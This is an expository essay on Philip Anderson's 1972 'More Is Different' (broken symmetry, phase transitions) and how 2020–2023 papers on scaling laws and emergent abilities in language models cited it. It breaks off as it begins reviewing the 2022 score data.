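# Anderson's "More Is Different" in papers on sudden capability gains in language models, and whether score thresholds are new laws

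## What Anderson argued in 1972, and how language models are measured

In "More Is Different," a four-page essay published in *Science* in 1972, the American physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of particles need laws and concepts of their own, even though every particle in them obeys known laws. In 2022, researchers quoted the title in papers on language models, which are computer programs trained to predict text. They applied it to abilities that small models lack and large models have, and that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew.

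Nobody disputes that more is different in the everyday sense when a test score stays at the floor for small models and climbs for large ones. The question is whether such a step is a law of the kind Anderson had in mind. Answering it requires knowing what Anderson claimed, which is more specific than his title, and how test scores are calculated.

### Reduction without construction

*Philip Warren Anderson* (2025), a memoir by his former students Chandra, Coleman and Yu, describes the prevailing philosophy of physics in the 1960s as the belief that reducing everything to its smallest components would let physicists reconstruct and understand everything. Anderson noticed that this conflates two beliefs. Reductionism is the belief that all matter, including minds and bodies, obeys one set of fundamental laws. He accepted it without reservation and thought that nearly all working scientists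 did too. Constructionism is the belief that someone who has those laws can work out the rest from them. He rejected it and denied that it follows from reductionism.

The distinction mattered for the standing of Anderson's own field, solid-state physics. The physicist Victor Weisskopf had divided research into "intensive" work, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" work, which explains phenomena with laws already found. Solid-state physics fell on the extensive side. Anderson had recently heard a leader in materials science cite this division at a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter physics. The speaker urged the participants to accept that there were few such problems or none. If constructionism were true, he would have had a point, because the rest of science would only be applying the fundamental laws.

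Anderson arranged the sciences in a hierarchy in which the elementary entities of science X obey the laws of the science below it, Y. Many-body physics, the study of large numbers of interacting particles, rests on elementary particle physics. Chemistry rests on many-body physics, molecular biology on chemistry, cell biology on molecular biology, and so on up to the social sciences, which rest on psychology. But Anderson argued that X is not "just applied Y". At each stage, he wrote, "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary", and finding them takes as much creativity as the stage below did.

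A regularity meets these requirements if it is stated in the concepts of its own level and is compatible with the laws of the parts but not derivable from them in practice. It can be called a "level-specific law", though Anderson did not use that term. New behaviour alone is not enough, because a law is more than a list of things that, for example, a pile of sand does and a grain does not.

Anderson made a looser claim elsewhere on the same page. He wrote that the behaviour of large aggregates cannot be understood as "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles", and that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity. A researcher can fairly quote this sentence when a large language model does something that trends in smaller models did not predict, because the claim is about new properties and failed extrapolation, and it requires much less than a new law.

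Anderson's denial of constructionism is mostly about what people can do. His best-known evidence is superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some metals at low temperature. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it about thirty years before John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did so in 1957. The delay alone shows only that the problem was hard. It supports Anderson if physicists were missing an idea rather than a longer calculation. He thought they were missing an idea, because the theory depended on a kind of order that nobody had pictured.

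Superconductors provide a good example of a level-specific law. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a graduate student who had attended Anderson's lectures, predicted that a current would flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating layer, with no battery in the circuit. Chandra and colleagues explain that the current is proportional to the sine of the difference between the superconductors' phases. The law is stated in terms of a new concept, phase, which describes each superconductor as a whole. Anderson and the experimenter John Rowell saw the predicted current in January 1963. Anderson doubted that Josephson would have found the effect without first understanding the order in superconductors.

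### From ammonia to a crystal

Most of the essay's physics depends on one sequence of examples, which starts with ammonia. An ammonia molecule has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms, and chemists draw it as a pyramid with the nitrogen at the top. The nitrogen end is negative and the hydrogen end positive, so the pyramid has an electric dipole moment, a separation of charge that points in a definite direction. This puzzled Anderson as a student, because a professor had just taught him that nothing has a dipole moment.

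The professor's argument was about symmetry. A symmetry is a change of viewpoint that makes no difference, such as exchanging left and right. The laws that govern ammonia treat the pyramid and its mirror image exactly alike. In quantum mechanics, it follows that any stationary state, meaning one that does not change with time, must treat them alike too. A pyramid pointing up favours one orientation, so it is not a stationary state. The nitrogen atom passes through the triangle of hydrogens by quantum tunnelling, inverting the molecule about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> times a second. The true stationary state is an equal mixture of both orientations, which has no dipole moment. The professor was right, and an undisturbed ammonia molecule has no lasting orientation.

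Anderson next considered phosphine, a heavier molecule with phosphorus in place of ammonia's nitrogen, and wrote that it inverts at a tenth of ammonia's frequency. This figure is far too high. Tunnelling splits each energy level of such a molecule in two, and the size of the gap determines the rate of inversion. Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016), in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*, reported that more than eighty years of attempts had failed to detect the gap. They calculated that it is about 10<sup>-10</sup> cm<sup>-1</sup> (a unit spectroscopists use for energy) in the molecule's lowest state. That corresponds to roughly three inversions a second, a billion times slower than Anderson supposed. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument. If anything, the change he was looking for appears earlier in the progression to larger molecules, since phosphine, with only four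 atoms, already keeps its orientation for a long time by molecular standards.

Anderson's next example is sugar, which has about forty atoms. Every sugar molecule made by a living organism spirals in the same sense, and none ever inverts, either by tunnelling or by thermal motion at ordinary temperatures, even though the laws of physics equally allow the mirror image. In Anderson's phrase, the symmetry laws are "not repealed, but broken". He added that it took living matter to produce unequal numbers of the two forms. A chemist who synthesises sugar near thermal equilibrium gets left-handed and right-handed molecules in equal numbers, so the symmetry survives on average over the batch.

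The sequence ends with crystals. In many of them, every repeating unit has a dipole moment pointing in the same direction. Reversing all the dipoles would leave the energy unchanged, but the crystal is so large that neither heat nor quantum mechanics will reverse them within a time comparable to the age of the universe. Physicists call it broken symmetry when an object stays in one of two or more states that are equivalent under the laws of physics.

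The quantum mechanics is the same from one end of the sequence to the other. What changes is how much a description can leave out. Someone who describes an undisturbed ammonia molecule as a symmetric mixture has omitted nothing about its stationary state. Someone who describes a crystal that way has omitted the fact that decides how it responds to an electric field. Orientation is a dispensable idea at four atoms and an indispensable one at 10<sup>23</sup>, and no atom along the way did anything new. (Even for ammonia, Anderson challenged his readers to predict the inversion from the fundamental laws without thinking of the pyramid first. He evidently doubted that anyone could.)

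Anderson used atomic nuclei as an intermediate case. Nuclear physicists long thought of the nucleus as a featureless round ball, then realised that some nuclei behave as if shaped like a football or a plate. Three, four or ten particles whirling around one another have no well-defined shape, and "football" has an exact meaning only for a very large number of particles. Physicists therefore reasoned from the large case to the small one. A big object of that shape would have a certain spectrum, and the measured spectrum looks like a blurred version of it, so they concluded that the nucleus approximates such an object. Anderson remarked that deriving this from the fundamental laws with a computer would require two impossible things: solving a problem with infinitely many bodies, then applying the answer to a finite one. This remark comes closer than the superconductivity example to a claim that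 the derivation is impossible in principle.

### Why a sharp transition needs infinitely many parts

A phase transition is a change of state, such as water freezing or iron becoming magnetic, that happens as a control parameter such as temperature varies. Anderson wrote that matter undergoes "mathematically sharp" phase transitions in the limit of large systems (N → ∞, where N is the number of particles). He left out the reason, which takes a few lines of mathematics. Kadanoff (2009) supplied it in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, whose title is a homage to Anderson's.

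Kadanoff used the Ising model, a simplified magnet. It consists of a grid of "spins", each of which is either +1 or −1, with an energy that is lower when neighbours agree. If H(c) is the energy of a configuration c of the whole grid and T is the temperature, the probability of finding the grid in that configuration is proportional to e<sup>−H(c)/T</sup>. Adding up these terms gives the partition function Z, and its logarithm gives the free energy F:

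$$Z = \sum_{c} e^{-H(c)/T}, \qquad F = -T \ln Z$$

The bulk properties of the magnet, such as its magnetisation, follow from how the free energy F changes with temperature and magnetic field. A grid of N spins has 2<sup>N</sup> configurations, so the sum that gives F has a finite number of terms. Each term is a smooth, positive function of temperature and field, so the sum is also smooth and positive, and its logarithm is smooth. The free energy therefore has no jumps or kinks, and neither does anything computed from it. Jumps and kinks can appear only when the sum has infinitely many terms.

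A toy case shows how a sharp step develops as a system grows. A single spin in a magnetic field of strength h, measured in units of temperature, has an average value of tanh h, which is an S-shaped curve through zero. If N spins are so cold that they all flip together as a block, the average per spin is tanh(Nh). At h = 0.01, this is 0.01 for one spin, 0.76 for a block of a hundred, and nearly 1 for a block of a thousand. The slope at h = 0 is N. As N grows, the curve approaches a step from −1 to +1, but it is smooth for every finite block.

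A cup of water is finite, so strictly speaking it does not freeze by a phase transition. Kadanoff describes a 1937 meeting at which the audience could not agree whether a partition function could account for a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote. Kadanoff concluded that phase transitions are partly a product of the human imagination, which extrapolates from large bodies to infinite ones. In *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, the philosophers Butterfield and Bouatta (2011) held that one can deduce the new behaviour by taking the infinite limit, that this does not make the infinite system physically real, and that a weaker but still vivid form of the behaviour already appears in finite systems.

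Their view fits ice better, and it suggests how to look for a transition in any finite system. One steep curve is weak evidence, because many ordinary functions are steep somewhere. Strong evidence is a set of curves, one for each number of parts, that get steeper in a regular way as the number rises.

### Anderson's cautions

In Anderson's sense, a new law adds to the existing laws and contradicts none of them. Before discussing ammonia, he explained that he did not mean that different fundamental laws take over at a new scale, in the way that astronomers need general relativity for the cosmos and chemists need quantum mechanics for the atom. All ordinary matter obeys simple electrodynamics and quantum theory, and his examples involve only ordinary matter.

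His other caution comes late, after some speculation. He had moved from crystals to DNA, which he described as a crystal that carries information, and then to the regular pulsing in time that living things seem to share. "To pile speculation on speculation", he guessed that specialisation of function might come next. But he then warned that there "may well be no useful parallel" between the way complexity appears in many-body physics and chemistry and the way it appears in the truly complex cultural and biological cases. The one general lesson he kept was that building a whole system up from its parts is all but impossible, while taking it apart can be very fruitful, as it was when biologists reduced genetics to biochemistry.

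Anderson had a worked-out theory only for inert matter, which matters for any use of his essay outside physics. For the levels above inert matter, he offered a hierarchy of sciences, some guesses and a warning. Language models consist of simple arithmetic but get their behaviour from human writing, so it is not obvious whether they belong with inert matter or with the levels above it. Anderson was also careful about borrowed terms. When particle physicists took "broken symmetry" from his field, he called their use strictly an analogy and left open whether it was deep or specious.

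Chandra and colleagues point out that the word "emergence" does not appear in Anderson's essay, although later tributes such as *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022) credit him with crystallising the idea. Anderson closed with a joke that he placed in Paris in the 1920s, in which Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us and Hemingway replies that yes, they have more money. He offered the exchange as a summary of his thesis, though it would summarise the opposite thesis nearly as well.

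### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, as Hanada explains in the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). A vocabulary of some tens of thousands of tokens is enough to spell out any text, including typing errors. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

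The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. To train a model, developers run it on real text, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust every parameter slightly to make that token more probable.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. Researchers seldom count them one by one. They use an approximation, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues did in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024):

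$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N is the number of parameters (no longer the number of particles) and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Computing the prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out the nudges takes about four more operations. One of the models in their study has 12 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. In papers, the scale of a model means its number of parameters or its training compute, which usually rise together.

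The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, in full the cross-entropy loss. It is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. If that probability were always one half, the loss would be 0.69, and if it were always one tenth, the loss would be 2.3. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

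### Scaling laws

That vocabulary comes from an influential study of how loss depends on scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out the ones that merely encode the vocabulary and word positions. They found that simple curves ran through the results. When data and training time were not holding the model back, the loss followed

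$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

and similar formulas held for the amount of data and for training compute. A fitted formula of this sort is a scaling law. It is usually a power law, meaning that multiplying the scale by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Here, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Halving the loss takes, as Hanada notes, around ten thousand times as many parameters.

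By this formula, a model with 100 million parameters has a loss of about 2.83 and one with a billion has a loss of about 2.38. The typical probability of the correct next token (its geometric mean) rises from roughly 6% to roughly 9%. The gains look small, but their regularity impressed people. The trends held over many powers of ten, so a laboratory could train small models, fit a line and predict the loss of a large one before training it.

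The line cannot go on for ever. Text is not perfectly predictable, and Kaplan and colleagues said themselves that the curves must flatten before they reach zero. More recent treatments build this in. The definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of the theory of deep learning, is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where C may stand for parameters, data or compute, L<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that no amount of scale removes, and A and α are positive constants to fit. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the part of the loss above the floor is close to a straight line.

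"Law" is too strong a word for these formulas. The constant N<sub>c</sub> depends on how the researchers cut text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues said that it has no fundamental meaning. Their advice to put extra compute mainly into more parameters did not last either. According to Hanada, a later team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on four times as much data as Gopher, a rival with 280 billion, using the same compute, and Chinchilla did better. The survey *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) puts "law" in quotation marks and warns that the exponents need not be universal, unlike physical laws backed by centuries of precise experiments. For the question of sudden abilities, it matters more that the formulas are smooth everywhere, with no value of N at which the loss changes abruptly.

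### From probabilities to test scores

People are usually more interested in whether a model can translate or add than in its loss, so researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A model's score on a benchmark is normally the average of its scores on the questions, and that average depends heavily on the scoring rule.

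The strictest common scoring rule, exact match, gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. Hanada reproduces some of GPT-2's answers to general-knowledge questions, along with the probability the model gave to each. Asked for the largest American state by land mass, GPT-2 answered "California", with a probability of 59%. California is a large state, but exact match gives this wrong answer the same 0 as an unrelated word. GPT-2 got about 4% of the whole test right, but on the 1% of questions where its probabilities were highest, it got 63% right.

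A score means little without its chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn. On a multiple-choice test with four options, this is 25%. For questions with open answers, it is close to zero and falls as the answer gets longer. Random guessing finds a two-digit number once in ninety tries on average, and a ten-digit number almost never.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe how multiple-choice questions are scored. Researchers take the probability that the model gives to each listed option, discard the probability it gives to everything else, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The option with the largest share counts as the model's choice, and accuracy is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if not. The result therefore depends on the wrong options as much as on the right one.

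A continuous score skips the final verdict and changes gradually with the probabilities. The probability of the correct answer is the simplest example. Another is the Brier score, which takes the same rescaled shares p<sub>i</sub>, compares each with what it should have been, and adds up the squared differences:

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)^2$$

where y<sub>i</sub> is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The best possible value is 0, and the worst, which requires complete confidence in a wrong option, is 2.

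An addition problem lets us compare the rules. Suppose three models of increasing size are given the question "47 + 38 =". The correct answer, 85, takes two tokens, and the multiple-choice version offers 85, 75, 84 and 95. The tempting wrong answer is 75, the result of forgetting to carry. The probabilities below are invented, and the scores are calculated from them.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
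|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 85 (correct) | 6% | 18% | 54% |
| Probability of 75 | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| Probability of 84 | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Probability of 95 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| All other answers together | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Loss per token on the correct answer | 1.41 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Exact match, if the model writes its most probable answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
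| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.26 |

The probability of the correct answer triples from each model to the next, so the loss falls by the same amount each time. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy are zero for the small and medium models and one for the large model, because only the large model gives 85 a higher probability than 75. The Brier score changes at both steps, but by different amounts. A model that gave each of the four options equal probability would score 0.75, and the small and medium models do slightly worse than that because they put so much probability on 75, the result of forgetting the carry.

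All of this concerns a single question, but a benchmark averages the scores on hundreds or thousands of questions. Even when every question flips from 0 to 1, the average can rise gradually if different questions flip at different scales. It jumps only if many of them flip at about the same scale. A score threshold is the scale, or the loss, at which the average first rises clearly above chance.

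## How the phrase reached papers on language models, 1972 to 2022

Researchers usually call an ability that first appears at a score threshold an "emergent ability". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) wrote the definition debated in later papers. They first defined emergence in general as "when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". They adapted this from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who wrote about Anderson's phrase in January 2022, and called it "rooted in" Anderson's essay.

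Anderson would probably have agreed with the statement, since he wrote something very similar. But it leaves out his claim that each level of organisation needs its own laws and concepts. That claim had disappeared gradually. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups used the phrase, or the word "emergence", for their own purposes, and Wei and colleagues cite them all.

### What Anderson called emergent

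The essay began as a lecture Anderson gave in La Jolla, California, in 1967. Chandra and colleagues date the lecture to 1969, but Anderson gave the year as 1967 in the essay itself and again later. He did not use the word "emergence" in the 1972 essay, but he later used "emergent". In *Is Complexity Physics?*, a column for *Physics Today*, Anderson (1991) described the essay as one of the early manifestos of a quiet revolution. Physicists had always reduced complex things to simple ones, and some were now studying how simple things give rise to complex ones.

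Anderson used "emergent property" fairly narrowly, to mean the new symmetry that a large collection of simple objects can show when it loses its own symmetry and that of the forces governing it. He explained that "emergent" was a philosophical term from nineteenth-century debates about evolution. It implied properties that do not already exist in a system or its substrate, and life and consciousness were the usual examples. An emergent property in this sense need not appear quickly or be surprising. A crystal's regular pattern is emergent even if the crystal grows slowly and a physicist watching it knows exactly what to expect.

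Anderson had no objection to applying these ideas to computer science. He wrote the column because physics departments had to judge job candidates from "strange fields" such as neural networks and learning systems, and he listed artificial intelligence among the sciences further up the hierarchy, along with geology and economics. He had also encouraged the physicist John Hopfield, who was developing a model of neural networks, to consider spin glasses, which are disordered magnets, as an analogue. As Chandra and colleagues describe it, the spins represented neurons and the random interactions between them represented the connections between neurons. Because of this correspondence, results about one system could help researchers understand the other.

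Anderson was wary of carrying ideas loosely from one subject to another. He feared that a general science of complexity might go the way of General Systems Theory, which he considered a well-meant but premature attempt at an overall structure. He and his fellow enthusiasts worked on specific, testable mechanisms. Some of these turned out to bridge two subjects, but he wrote that "if we value our integrity, we do not attempt to force the integration".

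Nearly twenty years after the essay, Anderson was still arguing about which ideas should count as basic science. Two particle physicists had written in *The New York Times* that the other branches of physics apply fundamental laws known since the 1920s and do not search for new ones. Anderson asked what broken symmetry was, if it was not fundamental.

### The phrase in the scaling-law paper

Kaplan and colleagues used the phrase in the closing discussion of their 2020 paper. They had found that loss falls smoothly as models grow, and they wanted to know whether a lower loss would make models better at tasks people care about. "Smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements", they wrote, and added "more is different" in quotation marks. They didn't name Anderson or cite his essay. They gave the example of an economy, whose smooth growth doesn't show which technologies are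 behind it. Smooth improvements in loss, they wrote, similarly "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

A model could learn to add without visibly changing its loss curve. Suppose that one token in every ten thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a large model gives the right answer a probability of 90% where a smaller one gave it 1%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average loss over the whole text falls by only 0.00045. When Kaplan and colleagues repeatedly trained a model with 3 million parameters, its loss varied by about 0.05 from run to run, more than a hundred times as much.

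The point is sound, but it runs in the opposite direction to Anderson's. His crystal as a whole has a property that none of its atoms has. In the scaling-law paper, the aggregate is the loss, which behaves predictably, and the unexpected changes are in the particular skills it averages over. A company's steady total can hide a failing branch in the same way, so the argument doesn't need a theory of emergence.

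Two paragraphs earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that their formulas might be analogues of the ideal gas law, which relates the bulk properties of a gas regardless of the details of its molecules. This comparison is much closer to Anderson's subject, because it concerns a law at a higher level. They did not apply the phrase "more is different" to it, and later writers followed them in using the phrase for abilities rather than the formulas.

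### Emergence without Anderson

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It also used "emergence" in a different sense, defining it as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". The section that contains this definition does not mention Anderson.

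"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" contrasts what engineers write into a program with what training puts there, and applies this contrast to thirty years of AI research. With machine learning, the method for solving a task emerges from examples. With deep learning, the features that the method relies on also emerge, such as the shapes that matter for recognising an object in a photograph. With foundation models, whole functions emerge. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a description in its prompt, although nobody had specifically trained it to do so or expected it to.

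Scale is part of that last example but not of the definition. A tiny network that learns, without being programmed to, how to tell a 3 from an 8 has emergent behaviour in this sense. The vocabulary resembles Anderson's because he too denied that something could be constructed, but he meant that a scientist cannot work out the behaviour of the whole from the laws of the parts. That is a separate question from whether an engineer intended the behaviour. Engineers built the first steam engines on purpose, and physicists still had to invent thermodynamics to explain them.

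In February 2022, Kaplan and four of his nine co-authors on the scaling-law paper returned to the argument about averages with a larger team at the AI company Anthropic. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) contrasted "smooth general capability scaling" with "abrupt specific capability scaling". The loss improves predictably, and performance tends to improve with it on average, but ability at a given task can appear suddenly. They explained that any one task is a tiny slice of a model's output distribution, so it can change quickly while the whole distribution changes smoothly. They illustrated this with weather instead of the economy, since a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

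Ganguli and colleagues don't cite Anderson's essay, and their argument needs neither the phrase nor his name. They added two points that concern abruptness, which Kaplan and colleagues had not mentioned, and safety. A harmful ability might be absent from every small model and then appear in a large one, with little chance for developers to anticipate it. Their explanation shows that an ability can change abruptly while the loss changes smoothly, but it doesn't show why. They said it was not clear when or why this happens.

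### Steinhardt's lesson about forecasting

In January 2022 Steinhardt reintroduced Anderson by name, summarising his essay as an argument that quantitative changes can lead to qualitatively different and unexpected phenomena. His examples included uranium, which sustains a chain reaction only when there is enough of it in one place, and, well outside physics, the specialisation of labour. He noted that a chain reaction has a sharp threshold while specialisation increases gradually, so he used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase in scale and kept "phase transition" for the sharp cases.

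Steinhardt's terminology is broader than anything in Anderson because it covers changes in what people find worthwhile as well as changes in a system. Two of Steinhardt's four main examples from AI are of the first kind. Researchers proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988, after the price of storage had fallen sharply. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Later, cheaper computing made deep neural networks the best method for problems where simpler algorithms had previously performed better. In both cases, the practice of a research field changed because laboratories could afford more hardware.

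His other two examples do concern models. One was the ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to perform tasks from a prompt. The other was "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and then, after perhaps a hundred times as much training, suddenly starts to solve new ones. The network stays the same size, so the "more" here is more training.

Steinhardt argued from these examples that trends break more and more often. He dated his four changes to about 1995, about 2015, 2020 and 2021. Most machine-learning researchers forecast by extending trends, and if breaks keep becoming more frequent, those forecasts will become less reliable. He conceded in a footnote that his list probably suffered from selection and recency bias, which is a serious problem for an argument that depends on the spacing of four dates. The milder conclusion, that researchers should expect some abilities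 that do not continue past trends, is much safer because it needs only one or two good examples.

Anderson had drawn nearly the opposite lesson. In his account, discovering the right concept makes a new level predictable, as it did for Josephson's current. He used the gap between levels to argue for a kind of research that yields laws, while Steinhardt used the gap between scales to argue for caution about the future. Steinhardt did not deny that someone might find laws for large models, but he was not writing about laws, and the sentence that Wei and colleagues took from him does not mention them.

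### The definition of an emergent ability

Wei and colleagues narrowed Steinhardt's statement to language models. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They measured size mainly by training compute, with the number of parameters as an alternative. In practice, "present" means that a test score is well above chance, so the definition covers abilities with a score threshold somewhere in the range of models researchers have built.

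Wei and colleagues then concluded that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the improvements of smaller models. This is right for the score itself, because if every small model scores at chance, a line through those scores stays at chance. But another quantity might still give warning of the jump. In the invented addition example, plotting the probability of the correct answer would have given good reason to expect the jump in exact match. Wei and colleagues knew of this difficulty. They found that loss improved on six emergent tasks even among models that scored near chance, although they added that this didn't show where the threshold would be.

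The defining sentence also doesn't require an ability to appear suddenly. An ability that rose gradually from 0% to 20% as models grew a thousandfold would satisfy it. Suddenness appears in the description of the typical curve, where performance is near-random "until a certain critical threshold of scale" and then rises well above random. Many readers have remembered the curve and forgotten the sentence, so they think emergent abilities are jumps by definition.

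"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" then moved further from both Steinhardt and Anderson by treating "emergence" and "phase transition" as synonyms. It says that this kind of qualitative change is also known as a phase transition, a dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems, and cites a 1987 paper by Huberman and Hogg. Steinhardt had kept the two terms apart so that gradual changes could count as emergent.

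The description doesn't fit phase transitions in physics very well either. A phase transition doesn't have to be surprising, and water freezing is one even though people expect it. Physicists look for a set of curves that steepen as the number of parts grows. Wei and colleagues plotted one curve for each family of models against training compute. Scale therefore has to be both the size of the system and the control parameter, which are separate quantities in a magnet, since one can heat a small magnet or a large one.

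Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property of the ability", and that better training data might lower it. In their example, one team found that training on written instructions improved performance on new tasks only in models with around 100 billion parameters, and another team soon got the same behaviour from much smaller models with a different design. Salt and pressure also change the freezing point of water, but chemists have formulas for calculating the change. Wei and colleagues offered no formula for how a threshold moves, and said that characterising a specific scale was not their goal.

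"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also counts a technique for using models as an emergent ability if it is useless or harmful with small models and helpful with large ones. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper keeps some of the Stanford report's meaning of "emergent", which is not surprising, since Bommasani, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang worked on both. It describes emergent tasks as unpredictable in the further sense that developers do not explicitly include them in training.

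An emergent ability in the 2022 paper can be one that small models lack, one that a trend line fails to predict, one that appears at a critical threshold, or one that nobody trained for. These features often occur together but don't have to, so evidence about one doesn't settle the others. None of them involves a new law. Wei and colleagues reported that there were "few compelling explanations" for why abilities emerge as they do, and they called for more work.

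### Anderson in the opposing paper

The best-known attack on emergent abilities, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), also opens with Anderson. In it, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. They credited "More Is Different" with popularising the idea of emergence. In their reading, more complex systems may have new properties that nobody can predict "even from a precise quantitative understanding of the system's microscopic details".

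This summarizes the essay better than the paper they were criticizing does, because it addresses the relation between a whole and its parts, which was Anderson's subject. It somewhat overstates his argument, which was mostly about what people can work out in practice.

"More Is Different" also describes a different failure of prediction from the one Wei and colleagues had in mind. They asked whether someone can predict what a large model will do from tests of small ones. A language model's microscopic details are its parameters, and anyone who has them can find out what the model will do by running it, since its outputs follow from them by ordinary arithmetic. Physicists trying to explain superconductivity could not compute a metal's behavior from the equations for its electrons in this way. Predicting a language model's behavior from its parts is therefore easy in one sense, but it tells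 us very little. Running a model gives its score on an addition test but doesn't explain how it adds. The lack of that explanation is the closest parallel here to the gap Anderson described.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not discuss microscopic details after their opening paragraph. They combined the wording of Wei and colleagues with a sentence from Ganguli and colleagues about abilities that emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly", and concluded that emergent abilities have two defining properties, sharpness and unpredictability, which became the focus of their experiments. This was fair, since both papers had encouraged readers to think in these terms, but the requirement of sharpness owes more to Ganguli and colleagues, who did not cite Anderson, than to the definition by Wei and colleagues, who did. The criticism, if correct, casts doubt on the sudden jumps in ability but does not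 affect Anderson's essay.

### What can be said for the citation

There is a good case for citing the essay as Wei and colleagues did. Anderson described his theory of broken symmetry as a general account of a "shift from quantitative to qualitative differentiation", and he denied that one can understand large aggregates by simple extrapolation from a few particles. He also described a crystal that "suddenly and unpredictably displays an entirely new and very beautiful symmetry". Schaeffer and colleagues later attributed both suddenness and unpredictability to emergent abilities.

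Anderson's method also supports the case. He lined up progressively bigger systems, from ammonia to crystals, and looked for the point where a rule stopped being useful. Plotting test scores against model size is the same sort of exercise, and in one respect it is better controlled, because the models in a family have a similar design, whereas Anderson had to change the atoms as he went. He also extended his ideas beyond inert matter. In the speculative part of the essay, he compared DNA to a line of type and observed that human speech and computing machines both handle information through regularity in time.

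Wei and colleagues said only that their general statement was "rooted in" Anderson's essay. They did not claim to have found a law, or a broken symmetry in a language model.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Right after describing the crystal as sudden and unpredictable, Anderson admitted that crystals might be a confusing example, because people could deduce their regularity in the mid-nineteenth century "without any complicated reasoning at all". He can hardly have meant "unpredictably" in a strict sense. He also thought extrapolation was hopeless only when physicists used concepts that suit small systems to predict large ones, and he did not think they should give up on predicting large systems altogether.

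The closest match to the definition is in the last paragraph of Anderson's essay: "Marx said that quantitative differences become qualitative ones". Steinhardt's statement and the one in the 2022 paper are versions of that remark. Anderson offered it and the joke about the rich as examples from economics of what he hoped to have said, and he thought the joke was clearer. An author who needs only the remark has as much reason to cite Marx as Anderson. Anderson's own contribution was to explain how the change happens in one class of systems and to identify the concept physicists had been missing. To make a comparable claim about language models, someone would have to find a concept that is needed to describe large models but not small ones, and then show that it predicts something.

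## The jumps reported in 2022

Wei and colleagues gathered test scores that other teams had published, mostly from five families of language models, and plotted them against scale. They trained no new models for the paper. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA came in thirteen sizes and its PaLM in three. The other two families, Gopher and Chinchilla, had four sizes each.

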